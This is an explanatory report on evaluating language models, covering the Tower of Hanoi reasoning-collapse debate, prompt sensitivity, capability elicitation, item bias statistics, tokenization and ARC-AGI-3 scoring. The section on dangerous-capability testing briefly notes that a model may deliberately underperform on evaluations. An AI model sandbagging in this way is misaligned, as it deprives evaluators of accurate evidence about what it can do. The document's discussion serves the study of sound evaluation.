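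Lawsen then argued that models deliberately stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from their revised paper. It does not explain the illegal moves in the lists. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023. In a transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model attempting a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps and stated at move 63 that all the disks had arrived.

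Lawsen also discusses a calculation that others had used to argue that language models must fail at long tasks. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of writing T tokens without an error is p^T. Over 10,000 tokens, that chance is about 37% at 99.99% accuracy per token and about 0.005% at 99.9%. A grader who requires perfection can therefore give a very low score to a model that rarely makes errors. Lawsen rejects the claim that failure is inevitable, because the calculation assumes that models can't notice their limits and adapt.

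The calculation doesn't fit the Hanoi results well either. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a model would still solve eight disks about 77% of the time, so explaining the collapse would take a much higher error rate. A model that got one move in 50 wrong would solve eight disks only 0.6% of the time, but it would also fail five disks nearly half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five disks. The error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

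Shojaee and colleagues answered a related objection, that the models had failed by bad luck, since models normally pick each token partly at random. When the researchers turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky draws but not a steady preference for a wrong move.

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that the original study included River Crossing puzzles that can't be solved. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study scored every answer to such puzzles as a failure. The revised paper drops them. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and that the first illegal move came as early as move 4. This is a good reply to the claim that long outputs or impossible puzzles explain the whole result, but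 later experiments showed that it applies only to the models they tested.

According to Lawsen, the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, with no known efficient method for the general case, so a model that followed the instructions would have done extra work that did not raise its score.

### Finding the method and carrying it out

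Shojaee's team also added a complete recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They found this surprising, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one. The result is strong evidence that the models did not fail because they were unable to find the method.

The result was the same with Checker Jumping, but the algorithm supplied there was a trial-and-error search. The model had to try moves and back up when they failed, so it still had to find the solution. The Hanoi experiment therefore better separates following a procedure from finding a solution.

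Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for famous puzzles probably appear in the training data. They compare this to a math exam that requires integration by hand, where a student can't complain that software would give the answer instantly.

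The program is good evidence that the model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, even if it learned the solution from a textbook, as most people do. It is weak evidence that the model could have invented the method. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model can carry out hundreds of steps without help, because the computer running the program carries them out.

### Shorter outputs and outside help

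If long outputs caused the Hanoi failures, asking for fewer moves at a time should have fixed them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, first released in July 2025) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for a fixed number of moves, then starting a new prompt from the resulting position. In ten trials per puzzle size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they performed worse and often got stuck moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

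In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues checked directly for truncation in their paper *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models up to 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed. They then had the versions without long reasoning move one disk at a time through a program that tracked the position and blocked illegal moves. Performance collapsed even earlier, because the models got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, and their second set-up replaced the demand of writing a long answer with that of reading the whole history of moves before each new one. Still, the two studies together make it hard to blame the Hanoi failures on output length.

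The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple had used for three pairs. So the models Apple tested did fail early, at three pairs, but their failures did not show a limit on reasoning models in general.

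The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, so that no actor is ever without their own agent. This solution takes 197 crossings. If a model can write all of them correctly but fails the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, length alone doesn't explain the failure. The Tower of Hanoi requires it to track a position that changes less repetitively. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where that pattern is impossible and few solutions exist. In those cases, it may have failed because it couldn't find a method.

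By November 2025, the Tower of Hanoi had fallen to a different harness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A program requested each move in a separate call, asked several times and accepted an answer once it was far enough ahead of the others in votes. Voting is very effective when errors are rare and independent. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and all wrong answers agree. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is

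1 / (1 + 99^k)

With a lead of three, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a million, so a run of a million moves would contain about one error on average. With a lead of four, the whole run would succeed about 99% of the time.

Voting fails if a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping, even though their prompt contained a full strategy for choosing each move. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. The models mainly went wrong when writing out the new board, where they added or dropped a checker in a long row of identical letters. Copying such a row looks like an added demand. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to remove it, but they didn't test this.

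They found another way to handle the hard moves. When the answers for a single move disagreed, their program had the model predict eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, and took votes from those predictions. With 12 checkers on each side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% with simple voting to 56%. With 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs.

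For the Tower of Hanoi, the evidence best supports the claim that the 2025 models could not reliably carry out the method at length on their own. They could write the method down, and they made illegal moves long before they had any reason to stop. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that such errors build up even when a task requires no search, which would make this a general weakness of long unaided reasoning. The voting results show that this weakness need not limit a larger system, although that system's success is partly due to the program that stores the position and chooses among the model's answers.

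The weakness also seems to be changing as models improve. On the larger checkers puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could write many moves per call than when it wrote one at a time, the reverse of the usual pattern among the models Pushkin and Abbé tested. It is the newest model in any of these experiments, and they ran it at a low reasoning setting. Nobody appears to have published results on these puzzles for the leading models of late 2026, so the collapse at eight disks was found in 2025 models and shouldn't be quoted as a limit on current ones.

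## Prompt wording and how hard the testers tried

GPT-5.2 solved more of the large checkers puzzles when the prompt let it write many moves at a time. An accuracy score always measures a model together with a prompt, so "the model scored 70%" is incomplete unless the prompt is also given. Evaluators usually test with only one prompt, which may be a poor choice.

### Best, average and worst

Which score matters depends on the claim. For a claim about capability, it is the best score over all admissible prompts, which are those that explain the task without giving away the solution. For a claim about usefulness, it is the average score over the prompts that users write, weighted by the share of users who write each one. For a claim about robustness, it is the worst score.

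The three summaries can disagree about which model is better, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions (20% of users) | 90% | 80% |
| Short question (70% of users) | 70% | 80% |
| Question full of typing errors (10% of users) | 60% | 50% |
| Best | 90% | 80% |
| Average over users | 73% | 77% |
| Worst | 60% | 50% |

Model A has the higher capability and the higher floor, but the typical user is better off with Model B.

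Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found a more extreme case among 16 older models. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with 74% on their best prompts, but their averages over all the prompts were 17% and 15%. A company that puts every request into one fixed template can choose the prompt that scored 74%, but people who type their own questions would get results much closer to the average.

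All three summaries are hard to estimate. Adding prompts can lower the worst score but never raise it, so that score means little without the list of prompts used. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and found no reliable way to identify the worst prompt in advance.

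Averaging a model's score over natural wordings of a prompt requires some idea of what people actually type, and a benchmark's official wording is a poor substitute. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) compared scores under the official wording with the average over natural rewordings, for seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the official wording gave a systematically different score, up to 15 points higher or lower.

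Luck tends to inflate the best score from several prompts. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tries each one on a different set of 100 questions. The highest of the ten scores will average about 77%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the highest-scoring prompt on new questions.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to eight reasoning models under three prompts. On one test of 77 questions, a small model scored 53% with a plain question and 70% when told to reply with only a letter. On 1,037 questions from ten other tests, the same two prompts gave 63.2% and 62.7%.

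### How much the wording matters

The best-known early measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only things like spacing, punctuation and capital letters. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no format was neutral. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different format.

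Much of this kind of sensitivity may come from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. They graded the answers by the usual mechanical methods, such as matching text or comparing the probabilities of the answer options, then again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the key. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under mechanical grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent from prompt to prompt.

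On mathematics problems, however, mechanical grading by a careful program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Reading a model's probabilities directly, as advised earlier, works well for comparing two sentences. But a model trained to chat may begin its answer with "The answer is", and then its probability for a bare letter is a poor guide to what it would have answered.

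Hua and colleagues go too far, though, when they say prompts have minimal impact on correctness. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and for 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened for 48%. Overall accuracy can stay steady while individual answers flip, because the flips cancel out. So an evaluator still needs to try several prompts before saying that a model can't solve a particular problem.

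Model graders also have prompts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five grader models five wordings of the same grading instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeating the same instructions gave 0.89, while rewording them gave 0.40 on average. Human graders who saw the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models agreed more when they checked whether a source supported an answer (0.69) than when they rated the quality of a conversation. Hua's graders had the easier job of comparing an answer with a key, so the instability is probably less of a problem there. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings.

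Wording still affects how well newer models comply, even when the grading is beyond dispute. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to answer questions in an exact number of words, and a program counted the words. Their main results leave out two Gemini models because of problems with the saved outputs. The other 11 complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version, so negation alone does not explain the gap. In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance by 18 points.

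Some of the wordings are unnatural, and a model could be excused for misreading them. But all five people the researchers asked understood "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as an exact requirement, and that wording still lowered the models' scores by 12 points. The most disruptive wording, "Use no word count except N", moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions instead, by adding typing errors, stray characters or irrelevant context, or by paraphrasing them. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. These are worst cases, because the researchers took the largest drop within each group of changes.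 They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

In Ku's results with full reasoning, by contrast, prompt wording made little difference. On the 1,037 LSAT questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under all three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores that high have little room to vary, but a small model that scored around 57% also varied by only 1.3 percentage points.

Reasoning may reduce a model's sensitivity to prompt wording when only the instructions change, which is what Ku tested, but it helps less when the question itself is garbled. When Romanou's team let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average loss from their most damaging word changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

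Prompt wording also matters more when the models being compared have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under several prompts. Changing the prompt typically had an effect about 14% as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Strong models stayed clearly ahead of weak ones, but models in the middle, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places. A single prompt can therefore be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to separate two models that are a point apart.

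### Which prompts are admissible

A prompt is admissible for a claim if it clarifies the task, the answer format or the stakes without supplying the part of the solution that the claim is about. If prompts could supply that part, a model could pass a test without having the ability being tested. For example, a model that can't add can still answer correctly when the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" Changing 34 to 35 shows that the model isn't adding, because it still answers 57.

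Worked examples show the format, but the model may also learn the rule from them. That is a problem if the claim is that the model could already do the task, but not if the claim is that it can learn the task from a few examples. To check whether the format was the obstacle, an evaluator can try examples from a different task in the same format. If these help just as much, it was.

Whether a hint is acceptable also depends on the claim being tested. In the car wash puzzle, the hint "the car has to be at the car wash" supplies the step that the puzzle tests. "Check for unstated requirements" gives away less, especially if the evaluator adds it to every question, including those with no hidden requirement, but a prompt that includes it still can't test whether a model notices such requirements without a reminder. Similarly, a prompt that contains the Tower of Hanoi algorithm can test whether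 a model can carry out the algorithm, but not whether it can find it.

"Think step by step" contains no information about any particular answer, so testers can use it to support claims about what a model can do when it has time to reason, but not claims about its immediate answers.

Allowing step-by-step reasoning is different from requiring it. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning corrected about 2.4 of Claude Opus 4.5's answers for every one it spoiled. One of Ku's prompts told the model to identify the premises and conclusion, then eliminate each wrong answer in turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on logical reasoning with this prompt than with the other two. The evidence is weak, because Ku made at least 16 such comparisons, and the chance that one of them would look this strong by luck is about 13%. Still, a model that already reasons before answering may do worse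 when it has to follow a prescribed procedure, and a test that imposes one procedure on every model favors the models that procedure suits.

Letting each model use its own best prompt avoids this problem but creates another, because the evaluator may search harder for one model's prompt than for the others'. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the rest on their defaults changed the leaderboard. A developer who honestly reports the prompt that worked best could have the same effect. For a fairer comparison, evaluators can give every model the same search budget, choose the prompts on practice questions and report scores on new ones. The same care applies to harness settings, which matter a great deal in interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, and to the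 instructions given to people who take the same test as a model.

### What it takes to have a capability

If a capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, the definition needs to say which conditions count. On the simplest definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin object that reliable success can be a coincidence. Someone who has memorized which vases in a collection are forgeries can sort them perfectly without being able to detect a forgery.

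On one proposed conditional account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at the task. Producing output directed at the task is called "trying" for short, without assuming that models have intentions.

They suggest testing whether a model is trying by checking that its output changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test, checks how often the rest are correct, and repeats this under other conditions. If the model reliably succeeds in at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

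A refusal is not evidence of inability, because a model that refuses to write malware isn't trying to write it. A fair comparison may also need different prompts for different models, since the same prompt can lower one model's performance more than another's.

The account can excuse too much. Suppose a model answers a question correctly but gives a wrong answer when the question contains a typing error. The typing error is irrelevant to the task, so under the behavioral test the model wasn't trying, and the evaluator discards the output. A very brittle model could end up with a high success rate on the few questions that remain. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this, saying that the evidence is weaker when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions and that their test is only one way to apply the definition. Evaluators who use the test should at least report how many outputs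 they discarded. Even then, the result supports only a claim about capability, and the evidence for a claim about robustness is in the discarded outputs.

### Failing to find a dangerous capability

When a test is for a dangerous capability, such as helping to build a weapon, one success under an admissible prompt is strong evidence that the model has the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluator may not have found the right prompt and an attacker may look harder. For this purpose, the best score matters even if almost no ordinary user would write the prompt that produces it. The evaluator's best score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, because nobody can try every prompt.

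How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model to show its best performance. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that a single attempt would reveal it 30% of the time if the model had it. One failed attempt lowers the evaluator's estimate only to about 41%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 3%, but ten refusals share a cause, so together they are little more evidence than one. A model may also deliberately underperform.

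The claim being tested also affects what a prompt may contain. If the claim is that a model can't help an attacker, the evaluator should allow any hint or worked example that the attacker could find in a library, because the attacker will include it.

Good elicitation takes much more than rewording the prompt. When Ku switched off the reasoning of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, their LSAT accuracy fell by up to 8 points, although changing the prompt had barely affected it. The better harness improved o4-mini's performance on the checkers puzzles by even more. An evaluator who tested only the weaker set-ups would have underestimated these models, however carefully they worded the prompts.

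In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published guidelines for separating real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or badly formatted tool commands. It asks evaluators to deal with the spurious failures before drawing conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025.

Further training is another form of elicitation. Harding and Sharadin argue that if a small amount of it makes a model succeed, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by how much computing power the training takes. An evaluator who found nothing could then state how much effort they put into the search and compare that with how much an attacker could put in.

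## Tests that suit one kind of system better than another

Two AI systems can get the same questions, prompts and amount of elicitation and still face different obstacles because they work differently. One may receive text in chunks that hide the spelling of words, while another may depend on notes that the harness deletes. If an obstacle is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, part of the gap between the systems' scores is an artifact.

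### Equal ability, unequal chances

Needlessly hard prose, Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty, can hurt one group of test-takers more than another. Psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if two test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have systematically different chances of answering it correctly. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues use this definition in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

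A group can do worse on an item without any DIF, because it may simply have less of the ability. Suppose 100 systems of type A and 100 of type B take a test. Judged by the other items, 80 of the type A systems are strong and 20 are weak. Among the type B systems, 20 are strong and 80 are weak. Their pass rates on two items might look like this:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, strong systems | 90% | 90% |
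| Item 1, weak systems | 40% | 40% |
| Item 1, all systems | 80% | 50% |
| Item 2, strong systems | 60% | 90% |
| Item 2, weak systems | 10% | 40% |
| Item 2, all systems | 50% | 50% |

Type A leads by 30 points on item 1 only because more of its systems are strong. Equally strong systems of either type do equally well, so the item shows no differential item functioning (DIF). On item 2, the two types have the same overall pass rate, but a type A system is 30 points less likely to pass than an equally strong type B system. Item 2 therefore favors type B, which the overall pass rates don't show.

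Nobody knows each system's true ability, so analysts usually match test-takers on the rest score, the number of other questions they got right. Zeinfeld's team did this for a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. The team ran each of six chatbots on the test 20 times. Chatbots did worse than matched students on two questions about diagrams of dissolved substances. On one of these, 92% of all the students answered correctly, compared with 48% of the chatbot runs. Chatbots did better than matched students on a question designed to catch a common misconception about table salt.

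The team also checked how often the method raises false alarms. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students, so there could be no real difference between the groups, and repeated the analysis 50 times. One standard technique still flagged several items in 8% to 10% of the trials. Another, based on logistic regression, was much steadier as long as the item separated strong students from weak ones.

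Even a real DIF result doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for item bias. The chemistry diagrams are an irrelevant difficulty for a claim about chemistry knowledge, but a fair part of the test for a claim about coping with a chemistry course. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analyzed 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics the tests were supposed to cover. Deleting every flagged item would have reduced how much of the intended content those tests covered, which is the other threat to validity that Messick described.

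### Few models and no neutral items

Differential item functioning (DIF) methods were made for thousands of students, and AI evaluators rarely have thousands of independent systems. Running six chatbots 20 times each does not produce 120 independent test-takers. The chatbots' scores also fell into two clusters, one for older models and one for newer ones, which makes it harder to match test-takers by ability. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions to test related statistical methods on data of this kind. The methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

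Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, avoided the shortage by using between 1,823 and 5,000 open models per benchmark, but they compared only five families, such as Llama and Qwen. They looked for items on which models of equal ability performed differently depending on their family, removed the half of the items with the largest differences, and ranked other people's models on the rest. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places. Removing the same number of items at random swapped only 11% to 25%. These results are a reason to ignore tiny leads, but they aren't evidence that the benchmarks favor a particular developer, because no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

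A larger problem is that the matching works only if the other items are fair. Suppose every question in a test comes as an image, and type B systems see images poorly. Their scores fall on all the items, including those used for matching, so the analyst pairs them with weaker type A systems and no single item stands out. DIF analysis can show that an item is harder for type B than the rest of the test would predict, but not that the whole test is unfair to type B.

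The usual remedy is to drop the flagged items from the matching set and repeat the analysis, which works if most of the items are fair. That is a strong assumption for AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard the same items were for models in English and in other languages. It found significant DIF in 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of translated math problems, and in 32% of those in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With so many items suspect, it is hard to tell which ones to use for matching.

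If a disadvantage affects the whole test, statistics on the answers won't reveal it. The evaluator has to know something about how the systems work, guess which condition hurts one of them, and change that condition.

### Letters that the model never sees

For years, chatbots told people that "strawberry" contains two *r*'s. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that software cuts text into tokens and replaces each token with a number before the language model receives it. If the tokens are "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers, and neither number shows which letters its token contains.

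*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that tokens don't make exact letter counting impossible. The number of *r*'s in a word is the sum of the *r*'s in its tokens, here 1 + 2 = 3, so a model could learn the letter counts of every token and add them up. It would have to get those counts from training text, whereas a reader that sees individual letters can count them directly.

Researchers still dispute how much of the trouble comes from tokens. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to count and locate letters in ordinary words. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but found its first position only 44% of the time and its last position 32%. Counting accuracy had little to do with how a word was cut into tokens, and more to do with the word's length and how many times the letter occurred.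 Accuracy at locating letters, though, fell as the token containing the letter got longer, which fits the idea that tokens hide positions. Tokens could still contribute to the counting errors, since every word reached these models in tokens and the study had no letter-reading model for comparison.

Some counting failures seem to arise after tokenization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models and found that they scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma and Qwen models gave the same number, usually 1, for almost every question. The paper's explanation is that the models encode the count early and suppress it before they answer.

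A wrong letter count is good evidence that a model's knowledge of spelling is unreliable, but weak evidence about its reasoning. People who speak a language but can't read it would fail the same question, and nobody would conclude that they can't think. An evaluator can separate spelling from counting by writing the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter is likely to become its own token. If the model then counts correctly, its trouble was with spelling, and if it still fails, it has trouble with counting that tokenization doesn't explain.

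*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 got "strawberry" right when asked directly, but that small changes, such as an extra *r* in the word, could still mislead ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. Its examples of errors are hand-picked screenshots, so they show that such errors still happened but not how often. If a model gives the famous answer for an altered word when it could have spelled the word out, tokenization doesn't excuse the failure. The failure counts against the model's care in checking, much as failing the car wash puzzle did.

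### Whether the question comes before or after the text

Most language models are Transformers. To choose the next token, a Transformer uses stored information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent model, such as Mamba, compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. Long texts therefore take less computation to process, but the model has to select what to keep before it reaches the later text that determines what is needed.

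*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the order of a prompt matter. A model that reads the question "When did Galileo move to Florence?" before a long article on Galileo has to keep only one fact from the article, while a model that reads the article first has to keep all of them. The paper proves a version of this for a simpler task, finding the elements that two lists have in common. A model that reads in one direction must store the first list to compare the second with it, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. Recurrent models trained on this task did better with the shorter list first, and the difference tended to be larger when their memory was small.

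Giving the whole prompt twice removes the problem, because the model has already processed the question when it reads the text again. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of 16 recurrent models by an average of 11 points over six tasks that involve finding information in text.

Transformers also gained from repetition, so that 11-point gain overstates how far ordinary prompts had put recurrent models at a disadvantage. Arora's team compared a Mamba model and a Transformer of the same size, trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Repetition raised Mamba's score from 34.7% to 46.5% and the Transformer's from 47.8% to 57.8%, so the Transformer's lead shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.3. For a pair trained on 10 billion tokens, the lead shrank from 17.4 points to 12.9. Most of the gap in these experiments therefore had a cause other than the order of the prompt.

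The Transformers gained because they have the opposite order problem. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 small Transformers multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and the answer options. These models read from left to right, so they can only use the text before an answer option when processing it. With the passage last, they did about as well as with no passage. Older kinds of models that read in both directions showed almost no gap.

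So the order that should help a recurrent model can hurt a Transformer, and a benchmark that uses only one order can favor one kind of system. Testing every system in both orders, or with a repeated prompt, is a better comparison. Order and repetition matter less for models that reason before answering. Step-by-step reasoning halved the gap in Ok and Lee's experiment. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), when Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models answered immediately, repetition helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none, but it made little difference when they could reason.

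More recent work also shows that the measured gap between recurrent models and Transformers can depend on the prompt. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a set of small models that differed mainly in how they store earlier text. To test whether the models would use an accompanying document, they replaced the answer to a trivia question in it. When asked the ordinary question, the Transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the best recurrent model 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the answer in the document, the two models gave it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time, respectively. The gap between them was 2 points with the first prompt and 13.5 with the second.

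The wider gap seems to come more from training than from the limits of a fixed memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single recurrent layer, of the size used in their language models, only on recall. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs of items from a text of about 16,000 tokens, so it had ample capacity. They then changed only the last fifth of the ordinary training, repeating sentences within the text and giving more weight to words that a long context helps to predict. This closed the gap with a normally trained Transformer in predicting rare word pairs that had appeared much earlier in the text, but made general language modeling slightly worse. Failing a recall test therefore counts against a particular trained model, and much less against recurrent models as a class.

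Some developers now combine the two designs instead of choosing between them. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer, the part of a Transformer that looks back at earlier text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites earlier work finding that even a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap on recall.

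### The ARC-AGI-3 games and their scoring

The harness, like architecture, can make a test suit some systems better than others. It became the subject of a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose earlier benchmarks were static grid puzzles.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. Twenty-five games are public, and the official scores come from private ones.

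The score measures how efficiently a player learns, counted in actions. For each level that an AI system completes, the score is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the score for a whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. To save money, the official runs stop a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so the system that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero.

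A low score can therefore mean that a system was slow or that it never finished. But slowness alone can't produce a score below 1% under these rules, because a system that finished every level just before the cutoff would still score (1/5)², or 4%.

Since the preview of the benchmark, the human baseline has changed from the second-best player on each level to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, since in at least one level an early guess could put the lowest number of actions out of reach however well someone played afterward. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a mediocre result on one level no longer kept an excellent player below 100% overall. Together the changes added about half a point to scores.

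The median covers only the people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical visitor's performance at the testing center. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

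### The case for one bare harness

The official harness gave every model the same brief instructions to win and to reply with an action, with no tools or advice about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives several reasons for this minimal design. The foundation wanted to measure how well a model handles something nobody prepared it for, as a person does at the testing center. If a programmer who has seen the games builds their own insights into a harness, the score reflects the programmer's intelligence as well as the model's. To show how little such a score can mean, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Using the same harness for every model also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

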